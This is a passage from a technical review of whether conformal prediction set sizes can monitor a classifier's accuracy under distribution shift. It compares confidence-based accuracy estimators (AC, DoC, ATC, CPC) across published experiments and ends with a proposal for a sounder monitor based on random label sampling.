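$$H(Y\mid X) \;\le\; h(\alpha) + \alpha \log K - (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\log(\text{average size}).$$

With four classes and a 90% coverage target, an average set size of 1.2 labels limits the entropy to 1.04 bits, and an average of 2 limits it to 1.71 bits. An average of 3 gives a limit of 2.23 bits, which is uninformative because the entropy of four classes can't exceed 2 bits.

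The bound shows that the labels can't be very uncertain when sets are small, but a poor model can return large sets even on a task where every input has an obvious answer. The bound therefore doesn't support the monitoring proposal, which relies on large sets to indicate uncertain labels. H(Y|X) is also a property of the data, so it limits how accurate the best possible classifier could be but doesn't give the accuracy of the classifier in use.

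The proof also relies on the coverage guarantee, and therefore on exchangeable data. It requires α below one half because h(α) increases only up to that point. For larger α, a miss rate slightly below α could require more bits than the formula allows.

The formula's limit on entropy relies on the sets reaching their target coverage, and in the noise experiment by Siahkali and colleagues they did not. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 images, the average set size was 0.83 with an 80% target. Assuming 80% coverage, the formula would limit the entropy to 1.43 bits. But the sets missed 70% of the true labels, and with that miss rate the same calculation gives 3.65 bits, which is above the 3.32-bit maximum for ten classes.

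Zhang and Bates object that one-sided bounds like these don't show whether a change in set size measures information. Their own theorem, from October 2026, bounds the change on both sides. It compares a model that sees some basic features, such as a blurred image, with one that also sees additional features, such as the missing detail. Each has its own LAC threshold. The reduction in average set size then satisfies

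$$I_2 - D_2 + \frac{\Delta\varepsilon}{\lambda_2} \;\le\; \text{reduction} \;\le\; I_1 + D_1 + \frac{\Delta\varepsilon}{\lambda_1}.$$

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the probability cut-offs without and with the additional features. I is the information those features add, measured by how much they lower the smallest achievable charge described earlier (one unit per label, plus 1/λ for a miss). D is the extra charge from errors in the model's probabilities, and Δε is the change in the share of missed labels. If both cut-offs are set using plenty of labelled data, Δε is close to zero. If the probabilities are also correct, D is zero and the reduction in set size lies between two measures of information.

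Under shift, neither condition is safe. For a monitor with a fixed cut-off λ, their definitions give an exact equation:

$$\text{average size} = H_\lambda + D_\lambda - \frac{1 - \text{coverage}}{\lambda},$$

where H_λ is the lowest charge that any rule could achieve. Average set size rises when the inputs become more ambiguous or the model's probabilities get worse, and falls when the sets miss more true labels. A harmful shift usually does all of this at once.

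The last term can be very large. If the cut-off in Octadion and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiment was 0.034, H and D together rose from about 4 on clean photographs to about 22 at the highest severity. But the average set size fell from 1.21 to 0.96, because the missed labels cancelled the whole increase.

Zhang and Bates could strictly check their bounds only on synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities. On real datasets, they had to assume that the model's probabilities were correct. The bounds are even looser for APS because they depend on how often the sets miss the true label for each kind of input, and calibrating on more data doesn't generally fix that.

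One of their experiments also shows that selecting features by average set size can give different choices from selecting them by accuracy, even when coverage is the same. They added features to a model one at a time, choosing either the feature that most reduced the average LAC set size or the one that most increased accuracy. They recalibrated the thresholds to about 90% coverage and averaged the results over the successive stages.

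| Data | Chosen for small sets: size | Accuracy | Chosen for accuracy: size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 classes | 2.24 | 75.0% | 3.61 | 76.8% |
| Letters, 26 classes | 2.75 | 75.6% | 2.88 | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.68 | 46.6% | 12.87 | 46.7% |

On the synthetic data, the more accurate choice of features produced sets 61% larger. Zhang and Bates gave these data a long tail of unlikely labels, and a feature that rules out many of those labels can shrink the sets without changing which label ranks first. On the letters and CIFAR-100, the two choices of features gave nearly the same results.

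## Do estimates built on prediction sets predict accuracy better than average confidence?

An operator can't tell how accurate a model is from an average set size of 1.4 labels. Other methods estimate accuracy directly from the model's softmax probabilities, without labels for the new data. They need the same inputs as a set-size monitor, which are the model's outputs on new data and some labelled source data, so set size should be compared with them.

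Let m be the model's top softmax probability for an input, and let S and T stand for source and target data. Average confidence (AC) takes the mean of m over the new batch as the accuracy estimate. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts the inputs whose confidence exceeds a cut-off t:

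$$\text{AC} = E_T[m], \qquad \text{DoC} = \text{acc}_S - \big(E_S[m] - E_T[m]\big), \qquad \text{ATC} = P_T(m > t).$$

ATC chooses t on source data so that the share of inputs with m above t equals the source accuracy. Garg and colleagues also tried replacing m with the negative entropy of all the probabilities. Guillory and colleagues' full method uses artificially altered images to fit a regression that predicts accuracy loss from the confidence difference, but the formula above doesn't require these images.

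Suppose a two-class model produces only four levels of confidence.

| Top probability | Share of source inputs | Accuracy on these source inputs | Share of shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The model's source accuracy is 80% and its average confidence is 90.5%, so it is overconfident. AC estimates accuracy on the shifted batch as the average confidence there, 84.7%. DoC subtracts the 5.8-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy and gives 74.2%. ATC sets its threshold t to 0.80 because 80% of source inputs have a top probability above that value, which matches the source accuracy. Only 60% of shifted inputs exceed t, so the ATC estimate is 60%.

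If the model is still right as often as before at each confidence level, its true accuracy on the shifted batch is 73%, and DoC's estimate is nearly correct. If the shift makes the model wrong more often at each level, its true accuracy could be 60%, and then ATC's estimate is correct. The operator sees the same probabilities in both cases. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine the target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift determine how the target labels depend on the inputs. No estimator can therefore work for every kind of shift.

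Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that AC is right on average if the model is calibrated on the new data. DoC instead assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same. If the gap is g_S on source data and g_T on target data, AC is off by g_T and DoC by g_T − g_S. For an overconfident model, DoC is closer whenever g_T is more than half of g_S, so the paper's claim that DoC can beat AC only if the gap grows is too strict. With gaps of 10 and 8 points, for example, AC is off by 8 points and DoC by 2.

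### Two-class set size is the same kind of count as ATC

For two classes and a LAC cut-off τ of one half or less, the earlier formula for average size can be rearranged as

$$2 - \text{average size} = P(m > 1 - \tau),$$

which is the ATC formula with t = 1 − τ. If τ is above one half, the average size is already a count of this kind. The two methods differ only in how they choose the cut-off. ATC matches the count to source accuracy, while conformal calibration matches the share of true labels in the sets to the coverage target.

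In the example, an 88% coverage target gives τ = 0.20. The average set size is 1.2 on source data and 1.4 on the shifted batch, and subtracting these from 2 gives accuracy estimates of 80% and 60%, the same as ATC's. A 90% target gives τ = 0.10 and average sizes of 1.5 and 1.7, so the estimates fall to 50% and 30%, which are useless. An operator could search for the α that makes the source estimate match source accuracy, but choosing ATC's cut-off directly from the same labels is simpler.

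With three or more classes, this equivalence no longer holds because average set size also depends on the lower-ranked labels. Results for ATC are then only indirect evidence about set size.

### How well such a count estimates accuracy

ATC did very well in Garg and colleagues' own tests. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling on source data. The image results come from a DenseNet121 network, and the review results come from a small language model.

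| Shift | AC: before, after | DoC: before, after | ATC: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected photographs and sketches | 18.1, 6.0 | 8.1, 5.8 | 3.9, 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6, 8.5 | 13.6, 7.9 | 3.3, 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 33.5, 12.8 | 5.9, 4.5 | 3.1, 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0, 2.4 | 2.4, 2.3 | 1.7, 1.6 |
| Entity-13, new subgroups | 38.3, 21.6 | 32.4, 21.2 | 13.6, 10.3 |
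| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 41.7, 29.9 | 35.1, 29.3 | 21.7, 20.1 |

Counting the inputs on one side of a cut-off, as ATC does, can therefore predict accuracy much better than average confidence. This is encouraging for set size, which is also a count. Temperature scaling matters less for ATC than for average confidence, because ATC refits its cut-off to the scaled probabilities.

The last two rows use datasets that keep the same classes but replace the subgroups within them. In a related dataset, for example, the class "domestic cat" contains tiger cats and Egyptian cats in the source data but Persian and Siamese cats in the target data. Every method's estimates were far less accurate on these datasets. ATC's estimates were off by 10 to 20 points, so they could miss a serious loss of accuracy.

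Kivimäki and colleagues got the opposite ranking on simulated tabular data with two features and two classes. They trained seven ordinary classifiers, such as random forests and logistic regression, and then increased the share of inputs that were hard to classify. They estimated accuracy from batches of 500 inputs, which is closer to the amount of data available in monitoring than the thousands used in earlier tests. With calibrated probabilities, the average errors of AC, DoC and ATC were 1.3, 1.6 and 4.9 points when the true boundary between the classes was a straight line, and 4.2, 4.3 and 12.6 points when it was a circle.

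ATC fails here because each input that falls below the cut-off lowers the estimate by one whole correct answer, even though a calibrated model that is unsure between two classes is still right at least half the time. In the four-level example, the share of inputs above the cut-off fell by 20 points, while accuracy fell by only 7 if the model was as reliable as before at each level. On shifted photographs, networks probably also become less accurate at a given confidence, so the larger drop that ATC estimates is closer to the real one.

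These are two-class problems, so the same bias affects average set size when it is used to estimate accuracy. For XGBoost with the straight boundary, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.6% at the strongest shift. ATC's estimate was off by about 6 points, twice the actual drop in accuracy, and AC's was off by about 1.

AC also failed when a model was badly suited to the data. Logistic regression can't represent a circular boundary, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%. Calibrated AC was off by 27 points, so it missed almost all of the loss, and calibrated ATC was off by 44. Across all these tests, AC's error tracked the model's calibration error, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for calibrated probabilities. But an operator can't measure calibration error on new data without labels, so can't use it to tell when to trust AC.

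### The direct test of a set-based estimate

Lu, Ahmed and colleagues compared conformal estimates with these alternatives in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*. Their method, conformal prediction confidence (CPC), builds a LAC set for each new input, averages the softmax probabilities of the labels in the set, and then averages the results over the batch.

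CPC's estimate differs from average set size because CPC uses each set only to decide which probabilities to average. A two-label set with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 contributes 0.475 to the estimate, while one with 0.36 and 0.33 contributes 0.345.

Of their two versions, CPC-ACC sets α to the source accuracy and CPC-AC sets it to the average confidence on the target data. Both choices are unusual, since α normally stands for an error rate. The choice of α can change the estimate a lot. In the four-level example, averaging the probabilities inside the sets gives an accuracy estimate of 76.7% with an 88% coverage target and 64.7% with a 90% target.

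Lu and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-B0 network, averaging five training runs, on the following shifts:

- CIFAR-10 photographs to the newer CIFAR-10.1.
- Fitzpatrick17K, skin photographs in 114 classes, from one dermatology atlas to another.
- DMIST mammograms, which the network rated for breast density, from one type of scanner to three others and from the original 33 institutions to an outside one.
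- Camelyon17 pathology slides, which the network checked for cancer, from one group of hospitals to another hospital.

The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling. ATC is the version that uses the top probability.

| Shift | True accuracy | AC | DoC | ATC | CPC-ACC | CPC-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 83% → 71% | 19.7, 6.0 | 18.4, 4.8 | 19.8, 1.6 | 19.9, 8.6 | 16.2, 15.7 |
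| Skin atlas | 37% → 51% | 21.4, 3.7 | 23.2, 2.4 | 35.9, 2.2 | 17.3, 0.8 | 1.1, 8.7 |
| Scanner 2 | 70% → 58% | 25.7, 11.8 | 22.7, 8.8 | 26.8, 4.8 | 26.0, 13.2 | 21.4, 9.3 |
| Scanner 3 | 70% → 68% | 19.2, 6.7 | 16.7, 2.4 | 22.5, 3.2 | 19.4, 6.9 | 17.1, 3.8 |
| Scanner 4 | 70% → 51% | 31.8, 17.3 | 28.8, 14.3 | 32.1, 5.6 | 32.7, 20.1 | 24.4, 14.4 |
| Outside institution | 67% → 52% | 36.8, 15.7 | 20.5, 8.2 | 35.8, 9.6 | 26.3, 16.8 | 21.1, 11.7 |
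| Pathology slides | 99% → 85% | 9.8, 7.7 | 20.9, 4.1 | 12.9, 8.0 | 8.8, 7.9 | 11.8, 4.2 |

The published table labels two different rows CPC-ACC in six of the seven comparisons. The seventh labels the second of these rows CPC-AC, which is almost certainly the correct label in the other six too.

Before scaling, CPC-AC predicted accuracy better than average confidence (AC) in six of the seven comparisons. Its most impressive result was on the skin atlas, where its error was 1.1 points, against 21.4 for AC. But the network's accuracy rose there, from 37% to 51%, so although CPC-AC estimated the level of accuracy well, this result doesn't show whether it can detect a loss.

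Most of the unscaled estimates were also too inaccurate to use. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, an estimator's average error should be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. Otherwise an operator would do better to assume that accuracy had not changed. Unscaled CPC-AC passes this test only on the skin atlas and the pathology slides. On CIFAR-10.1, it was off by 16.2 points when accuracy had fallen by 12.

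CPC-AC probably does better because the average probability inside a set can't exceed the top probability, so sets with more than one label pull the estimate below average confidence. That helps whenever the network is overconfident, even if the sets carry no information about the shift. Temperature scaling removes much of the overconfidence, and the extra reduction can then make the estimate too low. On CIFAR-10.1, scaling cut AC's error from 19.7 points to 6.0, while CPC-AC's hardly changed, at 15.7. If AC's estimate was still slightly too high after scaling, CPC-AC's was probably far too low, at about 55%.

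After scaling, CPC-AC still estimated accuracy more closely than AC on all four mammogram shifts and on the pathology slides. But AC's errors there had standard deviations of 11 to 13 points between training runs, so the lead is uncertain. CPC-ACC beat AC only on the skin atlas, where its error of 0.8 was the lowest of any method. In the other six comparisons, either DoC or ATC came closest. On this evidence, an operator who can apply temperature scaling has little reason to prefer a set-based estimate. Lu and colleagues point out that makers of commercial medical models often won't provide the logits that scaling requires. The unscaled results matter more to operators who can't get them.

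Some of those unscaled results look wrong, though. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so ATC should select the same inputs once it refits its cut-off, as Garg and colleagues also note. Yet scaling lowers ATC's error on the two-class pathology task from 12.9 to 8.0 points. The unscaled runs may have used a poorly fitted cut-off, which would also explain why ATC did so much worse in them than in Garg and colleagues' unscaled tests.

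The DoC formula in the paper adds the absolute difference in confidence to the source accuracy, so it could never predict a loss of accuracy. The scaled results can't have come from that formula, because an error of 4.8 points on CIFAR-10.1 requires an estimate well below the source accuracy of 83%. The unscaled error of 18.4 points may have come from it, since the correct formula would give that error only if the network became more confident on the new photographs. The printed algorithm for CPC-ACC, taken literally, would leave most sets empty for an accurate model, and the average probability in an empty set is undefined. These doubts most affect the unscaled comparison, which favours the set-based estimates.

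### Resetting the threshold from unlabelled data

Other methods use the model's confidence on new data to enlarge the prediction sets and restore coverage. These methods don't estimate accuracy, but their success depends on how much the model's outputs reveal about a shift.

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, modelled their method on ATC. Suppose α is 10%, and 10% of the new images but only 4% of the source images have a top probability below 0.40. The method then recalibrates on the labelled source images with an error rate of 4% instead of 10%, which lowers the LAC cut-off and enlarges the sets. It also estimates the error rate from the most confident images, and uses the smaller of the two estimates.

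With a 90% target and no correction, LAC sets covered only 38% of the true labels on ImageNet-Sketch. Yilmaz and Heckel's correction method nearly closed the gap to the target on several natural ImageNet shifts and subgroup shifts. They also used 90 corrupted versions of ImageNet to train regressions that predict the right threshold from average confidence and similar summaries, but these did worse. Confidence scores can evidently contain enough information to correct for many natural shifts, even when set size at a fixed threshold barely changes.

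The signal was weaker in a network that Yilmaz and Heckel trained with images from both source and target domains, because that network had high confidence in nearly all its predictions. The cut-off for the estimate from the most confident images was then at or near 1.0, and the estimate didn't improve coverage, although the combined method still helped. Yilmaz and Heckel's proof that the method works, adapted from Garg and colleagues' proof for ATC, covers only a simple two-class model of shift in which a misleading feature becomes more or less common.

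Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used entropy instead in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, an earlier version of *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*. With a 90% coverage target, their method finds the entropy value that 90% of the new inputs fall below. It multiplies every softmax probability by this value, or by its square for a stronger correction, but never by less than 1. More labels then exceed the original cut-off. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with the squared version.

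| Images | Fixed threshold: coverage | Size | Entropy-scaled: coverage | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% | 2.5 | 91% | 7.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 50% | 3.4 | 72% | 23.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 3% | 3.4 | 27% | 15.1 |

With the fixed threshold, the average set size is 3.4 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, although coverage is 50% on ImageNet-R and 3% on ImageNet-A. Entropy scaling makes the sets much larger, so their size is a stronger warning sign, but the two shifts are still in the wrong order because the sets are larger on ImageNet-R, where the model does better. The network's outputs don't fully reflect how often it is wrong on ImageNet-A.

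Kasa and colleagues also simulated a live stream in which random corruptions gradually became more severe. With the fixed threshold, coverage averaged 59%. The average set size was 3.1 over the whole stream and at most 3.6 in any window of 128 images. With entropy scaling, the average set size was 36.6 over the whole stream and reached 90.4 in one window. They report that unadjusted set sizes had "little variance, regardless of the empirical coverage" across several networks, and they consider this a fault in a measure of uncertainty.

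Using entropy to correct for a shift accurately is harder than detecting the shift. The multiplier needed to restore coverage grew roughly in proportion to entropy, or to its square, for mild and moderate shifts, but faster for ImageNet-R, so an operator would have to know the kind of shift to choose the right formula. The same problem would arise with a single formula for converting set size or confidence into accuracy.

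Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, prove that calibrating on unlabelled data lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most the model's error rate. With a 90% target and a model that is 70% accurate, coverage is at least 60%. To apply this guarantee to shifted data, an operator would need to know the model's accuracy on that data, which is what monitoring is meant to estimate.

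The reconstruction-based method that Alijani and Najjaran (2025) proposed in *WQLCP* doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence in this way, but an image can be hard to reconstruct and still easy to classify.

### Recent comparisons of accuracy estimators

Recent work on estimating accuracy without labels mostly builds on the same confidence-based methods. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends temperature scaling, DoC and ATC by fitting a separate correction for each class. The researchers tested their tool in 6,572 settings across six tasks. On real-world classification tasks, it reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods.

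Li and colleagues use separate corrections for each class because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. With a single correction, average confidence can match accuracy on source data because these errors cancel out, but they no longer do if the mix of classes changes. Combining several confidence scores gave the most accurate estimates. They mention conformal prediction but set it aside because prediction sets "do not directly reflect the underlying model's performance".

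Two other comparisons also leave out average set size. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) has as baselines AC, DoC, both versions of ATC and a method that reweights source errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses AC, DoC, ATC, ProjNorm and confidence optimal transport. ProjNorm measures the shift through changes in a network's parameters. Confidence optimal transport measures how far the model's probabilities on new data are from the source labels. It assumes that the mix of classes stays about the same, which would have been badly wrong for the smartphone skin photographs described earlier.

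*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on these estimators has mostly made strong assumptions about the source of a shift, and it studies cases where the population and the quality of the data change together. Set size is not inherently more robust to such mixed changes than other measures.

None of these experiments converts average set size itself into an accuracy estimate and compares it with the rival estimates on the same data. A study could do so by adapting Guillory and colleagues' regression. It would corrupt labelled source data in many ways, fit the relation between the change in average set size and the loss of accuracy, and then test the fitted relation on natural shifts. It would also need to test DoC and ATC on the same shifts, in batches of a few hundred inputs.

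## What can be concluded from a rise in average set size, or from no rise?

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether loan applicants will repay or default, and the bank gives it 1,000 new applications. For 700 of them, the top probability is 0.95 and each prediction set contains one label. For the other 300, the top probability is 0.65 and each set contains both labels. The bank will learn the outcomes in a year. They depend partly on interest rates, which are not among the model's inputs.

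| | Interest rates stay the same | Interest rates rise |
|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Average confidence | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy on the 700 one-label sets | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the 300 two-label sets | 65% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 65.5% |

The applications are the same in both columns, so the model's outputs and every number the bank can compute from them are the same too. An alarm that uses only these numbers goes off in both cases or in neither. If the alarm is partly random, its chance of catching the failure when rates rise equals its chance of a false alarm when they don't. More applications wouldn't help, because they would also look the same in both cases.

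*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) traces this kind of argument to Huber's work in 1965 and concludes that any method without labels needs an assumption that separates the two cases. The impossibility result from Garg and colleagues rests on the same reasoning and holds even if the operator knows the source data and the new inputs perfectly. In their example, either label shift or covariate shift could have produced the new inputs, and the model's error depends on which one did.

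In a version with a single blood marker, half the patients in the source data are ill, and the marker is positive in 95% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model that has learned these rates assigns a 76% probability of illness to patients who test positive and a 93% probability of health to those who test negative, and its accuracy is 82.5%. With a 90% coverage target, LAC gives positive patients both labels and negative patients one, so the average set size is 1.63. When the share of positive patients later drops from 62.5% to 36.5%, the average falls to 1.37.

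An average set size of 1.37 is consistent with either a fall or a rise in accuracy. If only 10% of patients are now ill, and the marker is as common as before among both ill and healthy people, this is label shift and accuracy falls to 72.5%. If instead the marker has become rarer, but each result still implies the same probability of illness, this is covariate shift and accuracy rises to 87%.

Letting the sets adapt to the new inputs doesn't remove the problem. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider a group of new inputs that may or may not belong to some class, and on which the model scores that class badly. A method without target labels has to treat the group the same way in both cases. Adding the class to the group's sets may make them larger than necessary, and leaving it out may make them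 miss the true label.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested label-free signals on about 590,000 payment transactions with artificial changes. The signals detected every change that altered the inputs but missed those that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. Real fraudsters have reason to cause the second kind of change, because they try to make fraud look like ordinary spending.

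These results rule out a guarantee, but a label-free signal can still track the error rate closely in a particular application. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, report that a monitor using only unlabelled inputs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with later error on climate texts.

### Assumptions that would restore the link

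If the relation between input and label has not changed, and the source data contain the same kinds of input, an operator can estimate the accuracy by reweighting the source data to match the new inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* calls this the common assumption in the field. Under label shift, the operator can reweight by class instead. The blood marker example shows that the operator has to know which kind of shift has occurred. Even assuming that the shift belongs to a particular mathematical family may not be enough. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that different shifts from one family can produce exactly the same inputs, and that others produce inputs too similar to tell apart in samples of realistic size.

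One could also assume that the model stays calibrated on the target data. The loan model's accuracy would then be 86%, which rules out the case where rates rise. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves this separately for each predicted class, but warns that a correction fitted to one period's labels may not hold after the data shift. Solozobov points out that such estimates are typically too high just when the relation between input and label changes. Even if the model does stay calibrated, that favours average confidence over average set size as a measure of accuracy, because a calibrated model can have the same average set size at different accuracies.

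Set size itself gives a bound on accuracy if the operator knows the coverage on the new data. Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction*, use prediction sets to bound averages of unseen labels. The same reasoning works for accuracy when the label in a one-label set is always the model's top choice, as it is with LAC. A one-label set then means a right prediction unless it misses the true label, so

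$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P(\text{one-label set}) - (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

On the noisiest CIFAR-10 images in the experiment by Siahkali and colleagues, 83% of sets had one label. An operator who still assumed 80% coverage would conclude that accuracy was at least 63%. Accuracy was actually at most 47%, because only 30% of images had a correct one-label set and another 17% had an empty set. With the actual coverage of 30%, the lower bound is 13%, which is correct but too low to be very useful.

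The remaining option is to assume that the new shift resembles past ones. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, describe a company that has checked for drift with labelled data for years, finds this too expensive, and uses the results of those checks to judge unlabelled batches. Garg and colleagues warn that the relation between such statistics and accuracy can vary a lot with the kind of shift. Collecting the right examples in advance therefore requires knowing which kind of shift to expect.

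A theorem by Shakhovska and colleagues shows how a good track record can be misleading. Suppose two models behave identically except that one also responds to a sensor's fault signal, which was off in all the labelled data. Both models get the same results on any test that uses those data, but one of them fails when the signal comes on.

### Detecting a change is easier than interpreting it

Suppose set sizes have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the inputs are independent. The average over a batch of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.8/√1000, or about 0.025. If the operator knows the source average precisely, a rise from 1.50 to 1.60 is about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. If the source average is also estimated from only 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.036, and the same rise is still 2.8 standard errors.

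Related inputs carry less information than independent ones. If the batch has 20 images from each of 50 patients, and set sizes within a patient have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows to about 0.065. The rise of 0.10 could then easily be due to chance.

Frequent checking also causes false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on unchanged data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Kivimäki and colleagues describe the usual remedy from industrial quality control, which is to set the limit at three standard deviations of the batch average. For batches of 1,000, the average set size must then change by about 0.076 to trigger an alarm, and daily checks produce roughly one false alarm a year.

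The limit must depend on the batch size. If a rise of 0.05 or more triggers an alarm, chance alone will trigger it on about 2% of days with batches of 1,000 and on 27% of days with batches of 100. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found the same problem in a widely used index of input change that has a fixed alarm level. On unchanged data, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, about 12 days with batches of 150 and fewer than 2 days with batches of 200. Singh also reports that correcting for multiple tests reduced other detectors' false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts for batches of up to 200 are identical with and without the correction.

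With enough data, almost any change in average set size becomes detectable. At 100,000 inputs per batch, the standard error is 0.0025, so even a rise of 0.01 is distinguishable from sampling noise, though it may have no practical importance.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured what happens when an operator responds to every change in the same way. In one simulated stream, only the inputs changed, and retraining the model with 2,000 labels raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. In another, the rule that determines the labels changed, and accuracy was 60.4% without retraining and 86.2% with it. A detector that used only the inputs caught the change in the inputs within 1,000 examples but missed every change in the labelling rule.

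Oda's monitor distinguished changes in the inputs from changes in the rule, but it needed labels to do so. When the labels arrived 1,000 examples late, it detected changes in the rule exactly 1,000 examples later. The delay did not affect its detection of changes in the inputs.

The size of a change can also be misleading. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) measured how far prompts to language models had drifted from earlier ones. In three collections of real prompts, larger jumps in drift tended to be followed by *fewer* violations of the limit the method is meant to enforce, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.66. An earlier draft called the drift measure a useful diagnostic, but the later version describes it only as a measure of how much a new prompt differs from earlier ones.

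### What each pattern means

A rise in average set size means that more labels now score within the threshold. On the blurred car photographs, the rise came with a large loss of accuracy. But the average also rises if the clinic sees more patients from a group with larger sets and equal accuracy, or if a software update flattens the model's probabilities without changing their order. Neither change lowers accuracy, so retraining in response would waste money. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same criticism of tests for changes in the inputs.

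Whether a rise is harmless also depends on what the operator cares about. *WATCH* (2025) calls a shift benign if conformal sets keep their coverage without including every label, whereas Nguyen and colleagues want an alarm only if the model performs worse. Moderate blur on the car photographs would be benign by the first standard and harmful by the second.

**A fall** in average set size doesn't show that accuracy has held up, because the model may have become either more or less confident. Under LAC, it has become more confident, rightly or wrongly, if two-label sets have become one-label sets, and less confident if one-label sets have become empty. Under the strict form of APS, empty sets can mean that the model has become more confident, so the operator also has to check the top probabilities.

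**No change** is consistent with nothing having happened. It is also consistent with wrong labels replacing right ones, as on CIFAR-10, and with a new relation between inputs and labels, as in the loan example. Sometimes the average hides a large change in the sets themselves:

| | Empty sets | One label | Two labels | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 5% | 75% | 20% | 1.15 |
| New batch | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1.15 |

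Coverage on the new batch can't exceed 75%, yet a monitor that reports only the average shows no difference.

**An average below 1 − α** is the only one of these patterns that proves a failure without labels. Coverage can't exceed average set size, so coverage in that batch is below the target. Accuracy may be unchanged, and the data may not have shifted. For example, suppose a two-class model has an average set size of 0.91 on source data, with a 90% target and no two-label sets. In batches of 1,000 source examples, the average falls below 0.90 about one time in seven by chance.

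### A sounder monitor

The simplest improvement is to report the shares of empty, one-label and larger sets separately. In a batch of 1,000, a share near 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a rise in empty sets from 5% to 25% would be easy to detect.

The operator can then check what happened to accuracy after similar changes in the past. Suppose there are labelled data from 40 earlier changes, such as new scanners, new clinics and software updates, and accuracy fell in 12 of them. Average set size rose in 9 of those 12 and in 7 of the other 28. Accuracy therefore fell in 9 of the 16 changes with a rise, so a rise increases the probability of accuracy loss from 30% to 56%. It fell in 3 of the 24 changes without a rise, so the absence of a rise lowers the probability to about 13%. With these invented but plausible numbers, a rise is a good reason to pay for labels but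 not to retrain the model immediately. The calculation assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones.

A small random sample of labels needs no such assumption. If accuracy is p, estimating it to within ±d with 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

labels. At 85% accuracy, that is 196 labels for ±5 points, 49 for ±10 and about 1,225 for ±2. If source accuracy was 85%, a one-sided 5% test with 196 labels detects a drop to 75% about 97% of the time, but a drop to 80% only about 61% of the time. The same labels also estimate coverage, to within about 4 points if it is near 90%, and show how often one-label sets are wrong.

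The operator has to label a random sample, because labeling only the inputs with large sets would miss the confident errors. Sampling at random within each size group is also valid if the operator weights each group's result by its share of the batch.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses unlabelled signals, such as changes in entropy and in the network's internal representation, to decide when to request labels and how many. Set size could be used in the same way. The system then obtains labels for a uniform random sample of recent inputs and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is too high, it stops acting on its own predictions and hands cases to people. In tests that included pathology slides from new hospitals, the system almost never kept operating above its error limit.

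Such a bound is more cautious than the ±5 points above. For a single check of 196 labels, Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, adds 8.7 points to the observed error rate. If the observed rate is 15%, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 24%. The bound must be wider still to remain valid over any number of checks.

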